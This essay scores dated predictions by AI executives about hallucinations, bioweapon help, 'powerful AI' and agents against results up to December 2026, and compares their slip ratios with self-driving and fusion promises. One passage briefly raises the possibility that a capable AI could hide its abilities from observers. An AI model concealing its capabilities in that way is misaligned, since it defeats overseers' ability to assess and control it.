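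How strict a 20 percent standard is depends on the questions. In 2023, staff at NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources and has Crovitz as co-chief executive, tested chatbots with known false news stories, and the chatbots spread the falsehoods 80 to 98 percent of the time. A drop from those rates to 20 percent would be a cut of at least three quarters, which many people would accept as "largely eliminated".

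NewsGuard's later audits of ten leading chatbots used different prompts, so the figures are only roughly comparable. The chatbots repeated false claims 18 percent of the time in August 2024 and 35 percent in August 2025. The rate rose partly because the chatbots, which had declined to answer 31 percent of the prompts in 2024, answered all of them in 2025. On these figures, Suleyman would have won a bet that ended in 2024 but lost one that ended in 2025, and "by 2025" could mean either deadline.

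OpenAI's figures show the same trade-off between refusing to answer and answering wrongly. In September 2025, the company compared two of its smaller models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be difficult.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (April 2025) | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini (August 2025) | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The newer model answered slightly fewer questions correctly but gave about 65 percent fewer false answers, because it declined to answer more often. It still gave false answers to a third of the questions it didn't answer correctly (26 ÷ 78). In a 2026 comparison using other questions, the best rate was 28 percent, from the Chinese model GLM-5.2.

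Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame the way companies train and test models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A model with a 10 percent chance of guessing correctly therefore gains from guessing. If a wrong answer cost *c* points, guessing would pay only when the chance of being right was above

*c* ÷ (1 + *c*).

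With a penalty of three points, a model should answer only if it is more than 75 percent sure.

People betting play money on Manifold's *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2025?* discussed stricter tests than Suleyman's, including a 95 percent reduction in hallucinations and known prompts no longer producing hallucinations when copied. One participant pointed out that any test must also count refusals. He would rather have a system that was right 80 percent of the time, was wrong 0.1 percent of the time and otherwise admitted ignorance than one that was right 99 percent of the time and wrong 1 percent.

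| Test of "largely eliminated" | Evidence | Verdict at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong at most 20% of the time, false news stories | 18% in August 2024, 35% in August 2025 | Reached in 2024, then lost |
| Wrong at most 20% of the time, hard factual questions | 26% for GPT-5-thinking-mini | Not reached |
| 95% fewer hallucinations than in 2023 | Roughly 55 to 65% fewer on NewsGuard's tests | Not reached |
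| Nobody can copy a prompt and get one | Still easy | Not reached |

Suleyman's claim therefore holds up on only one test, and only with the earlier deadline. In November 2025, the market put the chance of a fix by the end of that year at 8 percent. A follow-up market on Manifold, *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2028?*, stood at 40 percent in February 2026.

Altman made a more careful claim than Suleyman's in the same month. At a university in Delhi, a computer scientist who uses AI to invent recipes asked him about hallucinated ingredients. O'Brien (2023) quotes Altman as saying that OpenAI would get the problem to "a much, much better place" in "a year and a half, two years", and that by then "we won't still talk about these".

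His range ended in June 2025. The first half of the claim came true at about the right time. By that August, chatbots were spreading fewer than half as many of the falsehoods NewsGuard tested as in 2023, and OpenAI's new model was much more willing to admit ignorance. The second half was wrong. In September 2025, researchers at his company wrote that hallucinations "persist even in state-of-the-art systems". The following month, Willison (2025) described a report to the Australian government that had to be reissued. The original, dated July 2025, contained faulty citations and errors in its summary of a court case.

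### Help with biological weapons

On 25 July 2023, Amodei told a subcommittee of the US Senate that making a biological weapon requires some knowledge that people cannot find on Google or in textbooks. A six-month study by Anthropic and biosecurity experts had found that the models of the time could supply some of this knowledge, but incompletely and unreliably. Amodei wrote in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) that extending the trend for two to three years suggested "a substantial risk" that AI would "fill in all the missing pieces".

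The written sentence includes the condition "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place". The spoken version, as quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing*, does not. This affects the scoring because companies did add safeguards, so the absence of an AI-assisted attack by July 2026 is no evidence against the written claim.

Amodei was also predicting a risk, which is weaker than predicting an event. About a week later, he said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he wouldn't call it 100 percent and that "It could be 50-50". If that was his probability, his Brier score is 0.25 whether or not the prediction came true.

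A judge could reasonably use any of three tests. The most lenient is whether a developer could still rule out the danger. Anthropic's "AI Safety Levels" policy requires stricter protection for more capable models. Level 3 applies if a model can give significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to people with a basic technical background, or if the company cannot show that the model is well short of this. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with Level 3 safeguards, including programs that monitor conversations and block a narrow class of dangerous answers, and more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model.

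That was 22 months after the testimony and two months before the predicted period began, so on this test the claim came true early. But the decision was a precaution, as Anthropic wrote that it had not yet determined whether the model needed the new safeguards. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that the danger was "close enough that we can't rule it out". A company may be unable to rule out a danger because its models have improved, or because its tests have become too easy to be informative.

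*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a harder test, a randomized trial of whether AI helps novices in a laboratory. Among the 153 participants, help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether people completed a core set of biology tasks. So at the start of Amodei's window, AI was not filling in all the missing pieces for novices like these.

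A trial of this size can miss a moderate effect. If it has two equal groups and a fifth of the people without AI succeed, AI would have to raise that share to about two fifths for the trial to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The trial also used models from the beginning of the window, so it can't show what the much stronger models of July 2026 could do.

The third test is what companies concluded about those later models. In September 2026, Anthropic was treating Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached its threshold for help with known types of chemical and biological weapons, though this does not demonstrate that the model was dangerous. In November, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached a higher threshold, for help with new types. If the September judgement marks the arrival of the danger, the danger arrived at most two months after Amodei's three years ended,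 a slip ratio of no more than 1.06.

The prediction came true early if it meant a danger that developers couldn't rule out. If it meant measured help to novices, it had not come true after two years. Anthropic's own later assessment suggests it came true on time or slightly late. The last two results conflict less than they seem to, because the models tested were separated by more than a year of rapid progress.

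Amodei also forecast when the stricter safeguards would be needed. In November 2024, he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast, "I would not be surprised at all if we hit ASL-3 next year". He thought it might happen in 2024 and would be "very, very surprised" if it took until 2030. Anthropic applied the safeguards in May 2025, so the forecast was on time, unless "hit" means that Anthropic had shown that a model crossed the threshold. Amodei also had some control over the outcome, because his company decides when to apply the safeguards.

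Patel had raised the case of GPT-2 as an objection to Amodei in 2023. OpenAI had at first withheld the model in 2019, when Amodei worked there, for fear of misuse, and by 2023 the idea that it could do serious harm seemed laughable. Amodei replied that OpenAI had called the decision an experiment and had admitted that it might be unnecessary. He told Fridman that it was "actually dangerous to cry wolf", because people who see that one model is harmless will ignore the next warning. That is a reason to record warnings, including premature ones.

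### Brain-sized models, legal documents and educated humans

Claims about general ability are the hardest to score because people disagree about what the ability is. The earliest major one after Microsoft's investment in OpenAI came in 2019, when OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman set a target of building, within about five years, a system that could run a model the size of a human brain.

A brain has about 86 billion neurons and roughly 100 trillion connections between them. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. If a brain-sized model needs one parameter per neuron, OpenAI succeeded in ten months. But parameters are more like connections than neurons, and by that measure the target was "not reached", because no company is known to have trained a model with 100 trillion parameters by mid-2024.

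On a more generous reading, the target was only a computer big enough to run such a model. At one byte each, 100 trillion parameters take up 100 terabytes, which would fit in the memory of 1,250 of the leading AI chips of 2024. AI companies had clusters of more than 10,000, so the target was met on this reading. But nobody had much use for a model of that size, because companies had found that they could get more capable models by training smaller ones on more data.

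Altman's March 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*, was more accurate. He predicted that within five years, programs that can think would read legal documents and give medical advice. O'Brien reported in August 2023 that people were already using chatbots for writing legal briefs and even for psychotherapy, so the claim came true in less than half the time Altman allowed. A stricter standard might require advice good enough to follow without checking, and the Australian report shows that AI could still get a court case wrong in 2025. But Altman didn't promise reliable advice, so "early" is the fairer verdict.

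On the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2023, the host asked Amodei when AI would reach something like human level. Amodei answered that a model that seemed "basically like a generally well educated human" in an hour's conversation could be two or three years away. He added that such a model might still be unable to take over most AI research or change how the economy works, and that companies or governments might slow progress for safety reasons.

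When they spoke again in early 2026, for the Dwarkesh Podcast's *We are near the end of the exponential*, Patel told Amodei "You were right". But he remembered the claim as being about systems that are "hard to tell apart" from an educated person. That is a stricter test, because a model that talks like an educated person might still be identifiable by its unusually broad knowledge or an invented reference. The claim came true on time as Amodei worded it. It is less certain that Patel's version did, and his verdict was one interviewer's impression.

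Patel was nevertheless dissatisfied, because he had assumed that such a system could automate large parts of white-collar work. Amodei had warned against this assumption in 2023, saying that even a capable chatbot takes time to fit into a company's work and that research needs help at the level of the best experts. His forecast was good partly because it was modest, and listeners had assumed more than he predicted.

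Amodei's Senate testimony contained a bolder claim about ability that attracted less attention. He wrote that in two to three years AI might produce extraordinary insights across "broad swaths" of science and engineering. The mathematical results of November 2026 came about four months after the three-year mark. They are extraordinary, but they cover only mathematics and computer science. On the strict reading, the claim was "not reached", although he had said only "may".

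### "Powerful AI", part by part

Amodei dislikes the term "artificial general intelligence" and prefers "powerful AI", which he also calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he wrote that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" but that there were "ways it could take much longer".

Amodei's company was less careful with the prediction than he was. On 6 March 2025, Anthropic (2025) told the White House that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". When it announced the same document on its website, Anthropic wrote that such systems "will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" and attributed this expectation to Amodei's essay, which contains no such statement. Anthropic had changed "could" to "will", narrowed a year to a few months, and dropped the warning about delay. *2025 in AI predictions* records the firmer version. Anthropic's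 submission to the White House also states flatly that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which gives a third deadline, January 2029.

The document defines powerful AI by four properties, so it is possible to check how many of them existed in early December 2026.

| Property | What Anthropic's definition requires | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intellect | Matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | Yes in mathematics, arguable in computer science, not shown in biology or engineering |
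| Interfaces | Can use everything available to a person doing digital work | Yes, but not reliably |
| Long tasks | Works alone for hours, days or even weeks, asking for help when needed | Hours often, days sometimes |
| Physical world | Controls laboratory equipment, robots and machines through digital connections | Yes, where someone has connected them |

The intellectual standard is the most important and the hardest to apply. Anthropic's examples are biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering, but there is no Nobel Prize for the last three. In mathematics, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would satisfy almost anyone. Biology is further behind, because a good idea there has to hold up in experiments that take months. A single great result is also weaker evidence than it appears, because a prize winner can choose a promising problem, and OpenAI's researchers were still complaining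 about their agents' judgement in November.

Models can now click, type, browse and work with sound and video, though some products hand parts of this to separate models. Reliability has taken longer than Amodei expected. In November 2024, when Anthropic's model completed 14 or 22 percent of tasks on tests of computer use, he guessed that models would do such tasks "very, very reliably" in a year. He described human-level reliability as 80 or 90 percent. The best score on OSWorld, one such test, was 72.6 percent at the end of 2025, so models had not reached that level by his deadline. In early 2026, he still named computer use as one of the things holding back wider deployment. In November, the best model still failed most of the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

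Anthropic's prediction about long tasks said "hours, days, or even weeks", and because of the "or", a lenient judge could accept hours, which agents had managed by early 2026. In October, however, agents at OpenAI still could not finish most tasks of four to eight hours without help. Anthropic also made a comparison to a "highly capable employee", and an employer who gave such a person a week's work would expect a much better record.

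The fourth property is the easiest to satisfy because it sets no standard of skill. A model that can write and run a program can send commands to any machine that accepts them, and the definition doesn't require the model to run experiments well.

Amodei's original definition was harder to meet than Anthropic's. It required a model to use a computer better than the most capable people in the world, while Anthropic's requires only that the model can use one. It also required that the model's builders can run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, and that the copies can work separately or together. Anyone judging the prediction should therefore take the date and the definition from the same source. The essay has the more hedged date and the harder definition, so combining its date with Anthropic's definition would judge Amodei too leniently, and the reverse would judge him too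 harshly.

Amodei offered a simpler test in 2026. If the country of geniuses existed, he said, "we would know it", and so would everyone in Washington. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* objects that a capable enough AI could hide its abilities, or a laboratory could keep them secret. Apart from those cases, the test is a good one, and by it the country of geniuses clearly does not exist yet, because people in December 2026 are still arguing about whether powerful AI is near.

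Patel suggested another test, based on a job he understands, video editing. His editors spend months learning his taste and what his audience likes. He asked when he would have no preference between a person who had worked for him for six months and an AI that had done the same. Amodei guessed one to three years. One employer could check that prediction without a benchmark. The test also covers learning on the job, which Anthropic's four properties leave out.

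The prediction of powerful AI is still unresolved under every deadline. If "early 2027" ends in March, the firm version will almost certainly fail unless judges accept mathematics and computer science as "most disciplines". The hedged version runs to the end of 2027 and has a much better chance. Anthropic seems less committed to the date than it was. On a web page that was live in August 2026, it expected such systems "in the next few years" and thought they would surpass prize winners in "many fields", whereas its earlier definition said "most disciplines". The page is undated, so the wording may be older than August.

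### How far Amodei's date has moved

Amodei has predicted when powerful AI will arrive often enough that we can measure how his predicted date has shifted. This requires a single date for each statement, and the simplest choice is the midpoint of the range he gave.

| When he spoke | What he said | Middle of the range | Drift since November 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 2026 or 2027, if the trend continues | End of 2026 | |
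| February 2026 | One to three years, a 50/50 hunch | February 2028 | 0.93 |
| June 2026 | A year or two, if scaling continues | December 2027 | 0.63 |

The June statement comes from Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), where he wrote that powerful AI was likely if scaling laws held "for only a year or two longer". In the 19 months between November 2024 and June 2026, the middle of his range moved about 12 months later, so the drift is 12 ÷ 19, or 0.63. The expected wait shrank from 25 months to 18.

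The estimate varies a lot with the dates used. The earliest date in his range moved from January 2026 to June 2027, a drift of 0.89, while the latest moved from December 2027 to June 2028, a drift of 0.32. In February 2026 he also gave a narrower version of his hunch, one to two years, which lowers the February figure from 0.93 to 0.53. The drift is clearly positive and probably below 1, but the estimate is not precise enough to quote to two decimal places.

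If Amodei's predicted date kept moving back by 0.63 years each year, powerful AI would arrive around the middle of 2030. The same calculation gives 2029 for the latest dates in his ranges and the end of 2035 for the earliest. These are crude extrapolations from a few remarks. In 2026 Amodei said he wouldn't be surprised to be wrong by a year or two, and he put the chance of powerful AI within ten years at 90 percent.

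Forecast dates are comparable only if they carry similar probabilities, so a difference in confidence can also look like a change in the forecast. Four days after Anthropic's submission to the White House, Dario Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that he expected two, three or perhaps four years. The middle of that range is March 2028, most of a year later than the date his company had just given. But he was 70 or 80 percent confident in his forecast, and anyone who wants to be that sure has to name a later date than someone giving even odds.

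His 2023 forecast of AI at the level of a "generally well educated human" doesn't belong in the series of predictions about powerful AI. He said at the time that it was a lower threshold, and the forecast came true. Including it would make a correct forecast look like the first date he pushed back.

### Predictions that expected too little

Some executives have also underestimated AI. In January 2022, Yann LeCun told an interviewer that a model trained on text would never learn, for example, that when you push a table, an object on it moves too. He believed that no text explained this because it is too obvious to write down, so even a vastly larger successor to GPT-3 would not know it.

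Within about a year, OpenAI's language models could answer the question correctly, so LeCun was wrong if the test is his own example. That test may be too lenient, because by then his example was on the internet, where a model could have read it. Asking about objects and surfaces that nobody has discussed avoids this problem, and models now handle many such questions, although most leading models have learned from images as well as text. LeCun could still say that he meant an understanding of the physical world, which a correct answer doesn't prove. In 2023, Amodei thought that models did learn a physical model of the world "to some extent", but not how to move around in it.

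A claim that something will never happen has no deadline, so events can disprove it but can't confirm it. That makes it riskier for the speaker than a dated forecast. The linguist Emily Bender made a similar claim when she told O'Brien that hallucination "isn't fixable". Nobody has fixed it so far, so her claim hasn't been disproved.

Altman's 2021 essay erred in the same direction. He expected AI to give legal and medical advice first, then do assembly-line work within a decade, and make new scientific discoveries only in the decades after that. Legal and medical advice took half the time he allowed, and AI was making discoveries within six years, but robots had not taken over the assembly line.

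Altman has also admitted that he had expected AI to automate creative work last. He was wrong about routine creative work. By 2023, models could write a passable sonnet in a novelist's style but made what Amodei called "really dumb mistakes" in simple mathematical proofs. Altman may still be right about the best creative work. In 2026, Amodei listed writing a novel among the tasks he was least sure AI would master, because nobody can check the results automatically.

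## The AI record beside self-driving cars and fusion

A prediction that takes one and a half times as long to come true as its author allowed might still be good compared with other forecasts by people who build new technology. Self-driving cars and fusion power are useful comparisons. Companies in both fields have been giving near-term dates for their technology for years, often while raising money, and enough of those dates have passed to score the predictions in the same way as the AI claims.

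### Musk's self-driving cars

Elon Musk runs the carmaker Tesla as well as having founded xAI. He has made dated predictions about self-driving Teslas every year since 2013.

| When he spoke | What he predicted | Wait he gave |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | "Complete autonomy" | About 24 months |
| May 2017 | A driver can sleep at the wheel | About 24 months |
| March 2018 | Self-driving in "all modes of driving" | 21 months |
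| February 2019 | All self-driving features complete | 10 months |
| July 2020 | Basic functions for driving anywhere without a human | 5 months |
| January 2021 | More reliable than a human driver | 11 months |
| April 2022 | As capable as a human driver, or more so | 8 months |
| July 2023 | Full self-driving | 5 months |
| April 2025 | Owners can sleep in their cars in many US cities | 8 months |

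The predicted wait shrank until 2020 and then stopped shrinking. Between December 2015 and July 2020, his predicted date slipped three years in about four and a half, a drift of roughly 0.7 years per year. Between July 2020 and April 2025, it slipped five years in slightly less than five, a drift of just over 1. Both figures are rough because his wording changed from year to year.

Musk has faced few legal consequences for missing these dates. In September 2024, a judge dismissed a lawsuit by Tesla investors over his timelines, accepting Tesla's argument that the statements were "corporate puffery", or vague optimism.

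His best-known promise dates from April 2019, when he said that "next year for sure" Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road. Tesla opened a taxi service in Austin, Texas, on 22 June 2025. AP News' *Would you hail a 'robotaxi'?* (2025) put the fleet at 10 or 12 cars, though it misdated the million-robotaxi promise to January 2024. An employee sat in the front passenger seat of each car and could stop it. On 20 August 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported that the Austin fleet seemed to be working without these monitors. Some cars were already driving without them before that, since *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) gives 380,000 unsupervised miles by late July and over a million by 3 September.

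Tesla's fleet is still far short of the promised million. By late November, Tesla had registered 1,107 Cybercabs, its two-seat taxis without a steering wheel, in Texas, according to *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026). Riders had spotted 518 of them. Even if Tesla matched its one-day record of 285 registrations every day, it would need more than nine years to reach a million. The verdict on the million is "not reached", with a slip ratio of at least 4.5. On a more charitable reading, where any driverless Tesla taxis count, the verdict is "late", with a ratio of 4.3.

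Musk has also kept some promises. In June 2025, he said a Tesla would drive itself from the factory to a customer's home by 28 June, and one did. In January 2026, he said production of the Cybercab would start in April, and it did, though very slowly. He made both predictions less than four months ahead, and Tesla could arrange either event on its own.

According to Keenable, John Zimmer, the president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted in 2016 that most Lyft rides would be in self-driving cars by 2021 and that private car ownership would nearly have ended by 2025. Also in 2016, Ford promised a car without a steering wheel or pedals for ride-hailing services in 2021. Ford closed Argo AI, the company developing the driving system, in 2022.

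Waymo, Google's sister company, leads the field. In October 2026, Musk declared victory after Tesla's taxis drove more miles than Waymo's in Austin for one week, but Lambert (2026) calculated in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* that Waymo was still driving seven times as many miles nationally. Kothari puts Waymo's total at over 200 million miles in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. Tesla announced 10 million in December but did not make clear how many were driven with a monitor on board.

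### Three fusion companies

Fusion releases energy by joining light atoms, as the sun does. Physicists can make it happen, but almost every machine so far has used more energy than the fusion released.

In October 2014, the American arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin (2014) announced a compact fusion reactor that it said it could deploy "in as little as ten years", with a prototype in five. Eighteen months earlier, it had been aiming for a prototype by 2018 and a commercial system by 2023, according to ANS Nuclear Cafe's *Friday Nuclear Matinee* (2013). Both dates had therefore slipped about a year in a year and a half, a drift of roughly 0.7 years per year. In July 2019, three months before the prototype was due, the company was still building a test reactor, and The War Zone's *Skunk Works’ Exotic Fusion Reactor Program Moves Forward* described progress as slower than expected. Lockheed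 then cancelled the project without telling the public. Trimble's *Skunk Works Halted Nuclear Fusion Effort Before 2021* reported the decision at least three years later.

Helion, a start-up near Seattle, fits the slip pattern more closely. In 2014, it aimed for net power within three years, according to All Global News' *Helion Raises $2.2B to Advance Fusion Energy Commercialization*. In November 2021, Helion (2021) announced that its next machine, Polaris, would demonstrate net electricity in 2024, again about three years away. The target date had moved back seven years in about seven years, so the drift was close to 1. Sam Altman, the company's executive chairman, led the $500 million funding round announced that day and said the team had "a clear path to net electricity".

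Polaris had only just started running when the deadline passed, as Helion wrote in January 2025. In June 2026, Helion reported record temperatures and a new fuel mixture for the machine, but no net electricity. Neuhauser (2026) found in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* that the company had also softened its goals. Polaris now only has to demonstrate "electricity from fusion". The company's first power plant, once due to produce electricity by 2028, is now due to "begin initial operations" that year and reach full power in 2029 or 2030 at the earliest.

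Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a company spun out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is late in a more ordinary way. It is building a test machine called SPARC. In 2020, the machine was due to come on line in 2025, according to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at SPARC’s burning plasma ambitions*. Physics Today's *Investors flock to MIT fusion spinoff* reported the next year that the company also expected net fusion power in 2025. That means a value above 1 for

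*Q* = fusion power released ÷ heating power put in.

This is an easier goal than Helion's net electricity, because a machine with a *Q* of 2 may still lose more than half its energy in converting heat to electricity and electricity back to heat.

By July 2026, SPARC was about 80 percent complete. Kaufman reported in *‘It’ll take more’: CFS nets another $1B to chase nuclear fusion dream* that CFS's chief executive expected it to be ready, and able to show net energy, in early to mid-2027. In late August, Shankland (2026) promised a start "in coming months" in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, a post on the company's blog. Mentat traces the 2025 date to the company's original 2018 plan, so the start of operations has slipped two years in eight, a drift of 0.25 and the lowest of any company here.

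Commonwealth's target for its first power plant is now 2030, earlier than its original goal. In 2018, MIT News' *MIT and newly formed company launch novel approach to fusion power* gave that goal as a working pilot plant within fifteen years, or by 2033. The company originally left eight years between SPARC and the power plant and now leaves three, which makes the 2030 date harder to believe.

The table below scores twelve of these promises strictly, as of 5 December 2026. A plus sign means the promised event had not happened by that date, so the ratio is a minimum.

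| Speaker and date | Promise | Deadline | Verdict | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, December 2015 | Complete autonomy | December 2017 | Not reached | 5.5+ |
| Zimmer, 2016 | Most Lyft rides self-driving | 2021 | Not reached | 1.9+ |
| Zimmer, 2016 | Car ownership nearly over | 2025 | Not reached | 1.1+ |
| Ford, August 2016 | Driverless car for ride-hailing | 2021 | Not reached | 1.9+ |
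| Musk, April 2019 | A million robotaxis | 2020 | Not reached | 4.5+ |
| Musk, January 2025 | Unsupervised taxi service in Austin | June 2025 | Late | 3.7 |
| Helion, 2014 | Net power | 2017 | Not reached | 4.0+ |
| Lockheed, October 2014 | Prototype | October 2019 | Not reached | 2.4+ |
| Lockheed, October 2014 | Reactor deployed | October 2024 | Not reached | 1.2+ |
| Commonwealth, September 2020 | SPARC on line | 2025 | Not reached | 1.2+ |
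| Helion, November 2021 | Net electricity | 2024 | Not reached | 1.6+ |
| Commonwealth, late 2021 | Net fusion power | 2025 | Not reached | 1.2+ |

None of the twelve predictions came true on time, and the median slip ratio is at least 1.9. Looser criteria would improve only Musk's results. His Austin service counts as on time if a monitor in the passenger seat is allowed, and his two older promises count as "late" if a driverless service in a few cities is enough. Lockheed's ratios understate its failure because they measure a growing delay, although work on the reactor has stopped.

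### Musk's predictions about AI

Musk has made similar promises about AI, so his record in the two fields can be compared. In July 2020, he promised a car that could drive anywhere by December and said that AI would be "vastly smarter" than humans in under five years. His later AI predictions count as those of a frontier AI executive, but this one doesn't, because he had left OpenAI's board by then and did not found xAI until 2023.

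| When he spoke | What he predicted | Deadline | Strict verdict | Charitable verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | AI "vastly smarter" than humans | July 2025 | Not reached, 1.3+ | Not reached, 1.3+ |
| March 2024 | AI "probably" smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Not reached, 1.5+ | Late, 1.5 |
| April 2024 | AI smarter than the smartest human | April 2026 | Not reached, 1.3+ | Late, 1.3 |
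| Mid-2025 | Superintelligence, "smarter than any human at anything" | End of 2026 | Open | Open |

Quartz quotes the April 2024 version of the prediction as "probably in the next year", then "like within two years". *2025 in AI predictions* judged the March version "mostly false" but found it hard to evaluate because AI is so much better at some things than others. By November 2026, AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which no human had managed, yet the best model still failed most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. The proof is enough for the charitable verdicts, but the strict ones depend on AI being at least as capable as any person across ordinary intellectual work.

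Musk said that superintelligence might arrive in 2025 and that, if it didn't, it would come "next year for sure". His definition covers anything a human can do, and with less than a month of 2025 left, AI is very unlikely to meet it this year.

His predicted date for AI has moved less than his date for self-driving cars. It moved about a year and a half between July 2020 and mid-2025, a drift of 0.3. But between March 2024 and mid-2025, it moved a year in fifteen months, a drift of 0.8. His self-driving dates followed a similar pattern, drifting moderately at first and then staying about a year or less away. Both AI figures are approximate, because "vastly smarter" and "smarter than any human at anything" are different standards, and he was not equally sure each time.

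The ratios can't yet show that Musk forecasts AI better than self-driving cars. His 2024 AI claim has a ratio of at least 1.5, against 4.5 for the million robotaxis, but most of this gap comes from the age of the claims. In January 2022, when the robotaxi promise was as old as the AI claim is now, its ratio was 1.6. AI has, however, come further in that time than robotaxis had. Tesla had no driverless taxis in January 2022, while AI in December 2026 already surpasses the best humans at some of the hardest intellectual work.

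### Twenty-one AI claims

The pool of AI claims includes those judged in the preceding sections if the speaker was a frontier AI executive at the time and either the deadline has passed or the event has happened. It also includes one written forecast by OpenAI as a company. It excludes Kevin Weil's claim about programming contests because it depends on the same contests as Altman's, and Musk's April 2024 claim because it repeats the one he made in March. It also excludes Zuckerberg's claims about the share of Meta's code for lack of data, and LeCun's claim about what language models would never learn because it had no deadline.

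| Speaker and date | Claim | Deadline | Strict verdict | Charitable verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brockman, 2019 | System that can run a brain-sized model | 2024 | Not reached, 1.0+ | Early, 0.2 |
| Altman, March 2021 | Programs read legal documents and give medical advice | March 2026 | Early, 0.5 | Early, 0.5 |
| Altman, June 2023 | Hallucinations much rarer and no longer a topic | June 2025 | Not reached, 1.7+ | On time |
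| Amodei, July 2023 | Risk that AI fills gaps in bioweapons knowledge | July 2026 | Late, 1.1 | Early, 0.6 |
| Amodei, July 2023 | Extraordinary insights across much of science | July 2026 | Not reached, 1.1+ | Late, 1.1 |
| Amodei, August 2023 | AI converses like a well-educated person | August 2026 | On time | On time |
| Musk, March 2024 | AI smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Not reached, 1.5+ | Late, 1.5 |
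| Amodei, November 2024 | 90 percent on SWE-bench Verified | September or November 2025 | Late, 1.7 | Late, 1.4 |
| Amodei, November 2024 | Stricter "ASL-3" safeguards needed | End of 2025 | On time | On time |
| Amodei, November 2024 | AI uses computers very reliably | November 2025 | Not reached, 2.1+ | Not reached, 2.1+ |
| Altman, January 2025 | Agents join the workforce | End of 2025 | Not reached, 1.9+ | On time |
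| Altman, January 2025 | Agents change companies' output | End of 2025 | Not reached, 1.9+ | Late, 1.2 |
| Zuckerberg, January 2025 | AI works as a mid-level engineer | End of 2025 | Late, 1.4 | On time |
| Hassabis, January 2025 | AI-designed drugs in trials | End of 2025 | Not reached, 1.9+ | Not reached, 1.9+ |
| Altman, February 2025 | First place in competitive programming | End of 2025 | Late, 1.6 | Early, 0.7 |
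| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90 percent of code | September 2025 | Not reached, 3.4+ | Late, 1.7 |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes essentially all code | March 2026 | Not reached, 1.7+ | Not reached, 1.7+ |
| Clinton, April 2025 | AI employees on company networks | April 2026 | Not reached, 1.6+ | On time |
| Altman, June 2025 | AI finds novel insights | 2026 | On time | On time |
| Altman and Pachocki, October 2025 | AI research intern | September 2026 | Not reached, 1.2+ | On time, 0.9 |
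| OpenAI, November 2025 | More significant discoveries | 2028 | Early, under 0.5 | Early, under 0.5 |

On strict readings, five of the 21 claims (24 percent) came true early or on time, four came true late, and twelve have not come true. The median slip ratio is at least 1.5 if each on-time claim without a ratio counts as 1, and it has no upper limit yet because more than half of the events have not happened. On charitable readings, thirteen claims (62 percent) came true early or on time, three have not come true, and the median ratio is 1.

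Another judge could reverse a few of these verdicts. For example, one who required measured evidence that AI helps novices would mark Amodei's warning about biological weapons "not reached".

### What happens when the pool changes

| Claims counted | Number | Early or on time, strict | Not reached, strict | Median ratio, strict | Early or on time, charitable | Median ratio, charitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
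| All AI claims | 21 | 5 | 12 | 1.5+ | 13 | 1.0 |
| AI, without targets | 18 | 5 | 9 | 1.5+ | 11 | 1.0 |
| AI, without Amodei | 13 | 3 | 8 | 1.5+ | 10 | 1.0 |
| AI, without Altman | 14 | 3 | 8 | 1.5+ | 7 | 1.1 |
| AI, past deadlines only | 19 | 3 | 12 | 1.6+ | 11 | 1.0 |
| Cars and fusion | 12 | 0 | 11 | 1.9+ | 1 | 1.8+ |
| Cars and fusion, without Musk | 9 | 0 | 9 | 1.6+ | 0 | 1.6+ |

Removing a speaker hardly changes the strict result for AI. Choosing a strict or charitable reading affects the results far more than anything else in the table. Musk made the promises behind three of the four highest ratios in cars and fusion. Without him, the two groups look more alike, with no real difference between the strict medians of at least 1.6 for cars and fusion and at least 1.5 for AI.

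The share of successes differs more, but the numbers are small. If the 33 strict verdicts were assigned at random, all five successes would fall among the AI claims about 9 percent of the time. On charitable readings, a split in successes at least as lopsided as thirteen to one would happen by chance about three times in a thousand. Both calculations overstate the evidence because they treat the claims as independent. Amodei and Altman made fifteen of the 21 AI claims, and several depend on the same thing, such as how reliably agents can finish a long task.

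The AI score falls to three successes in 19 without the two claims whose deadlines are still ahead. Those two were counted only because they came true early, while unfulfilled predictions with future deadlines, such as the one-person billion-dollar company, are not yet counted.

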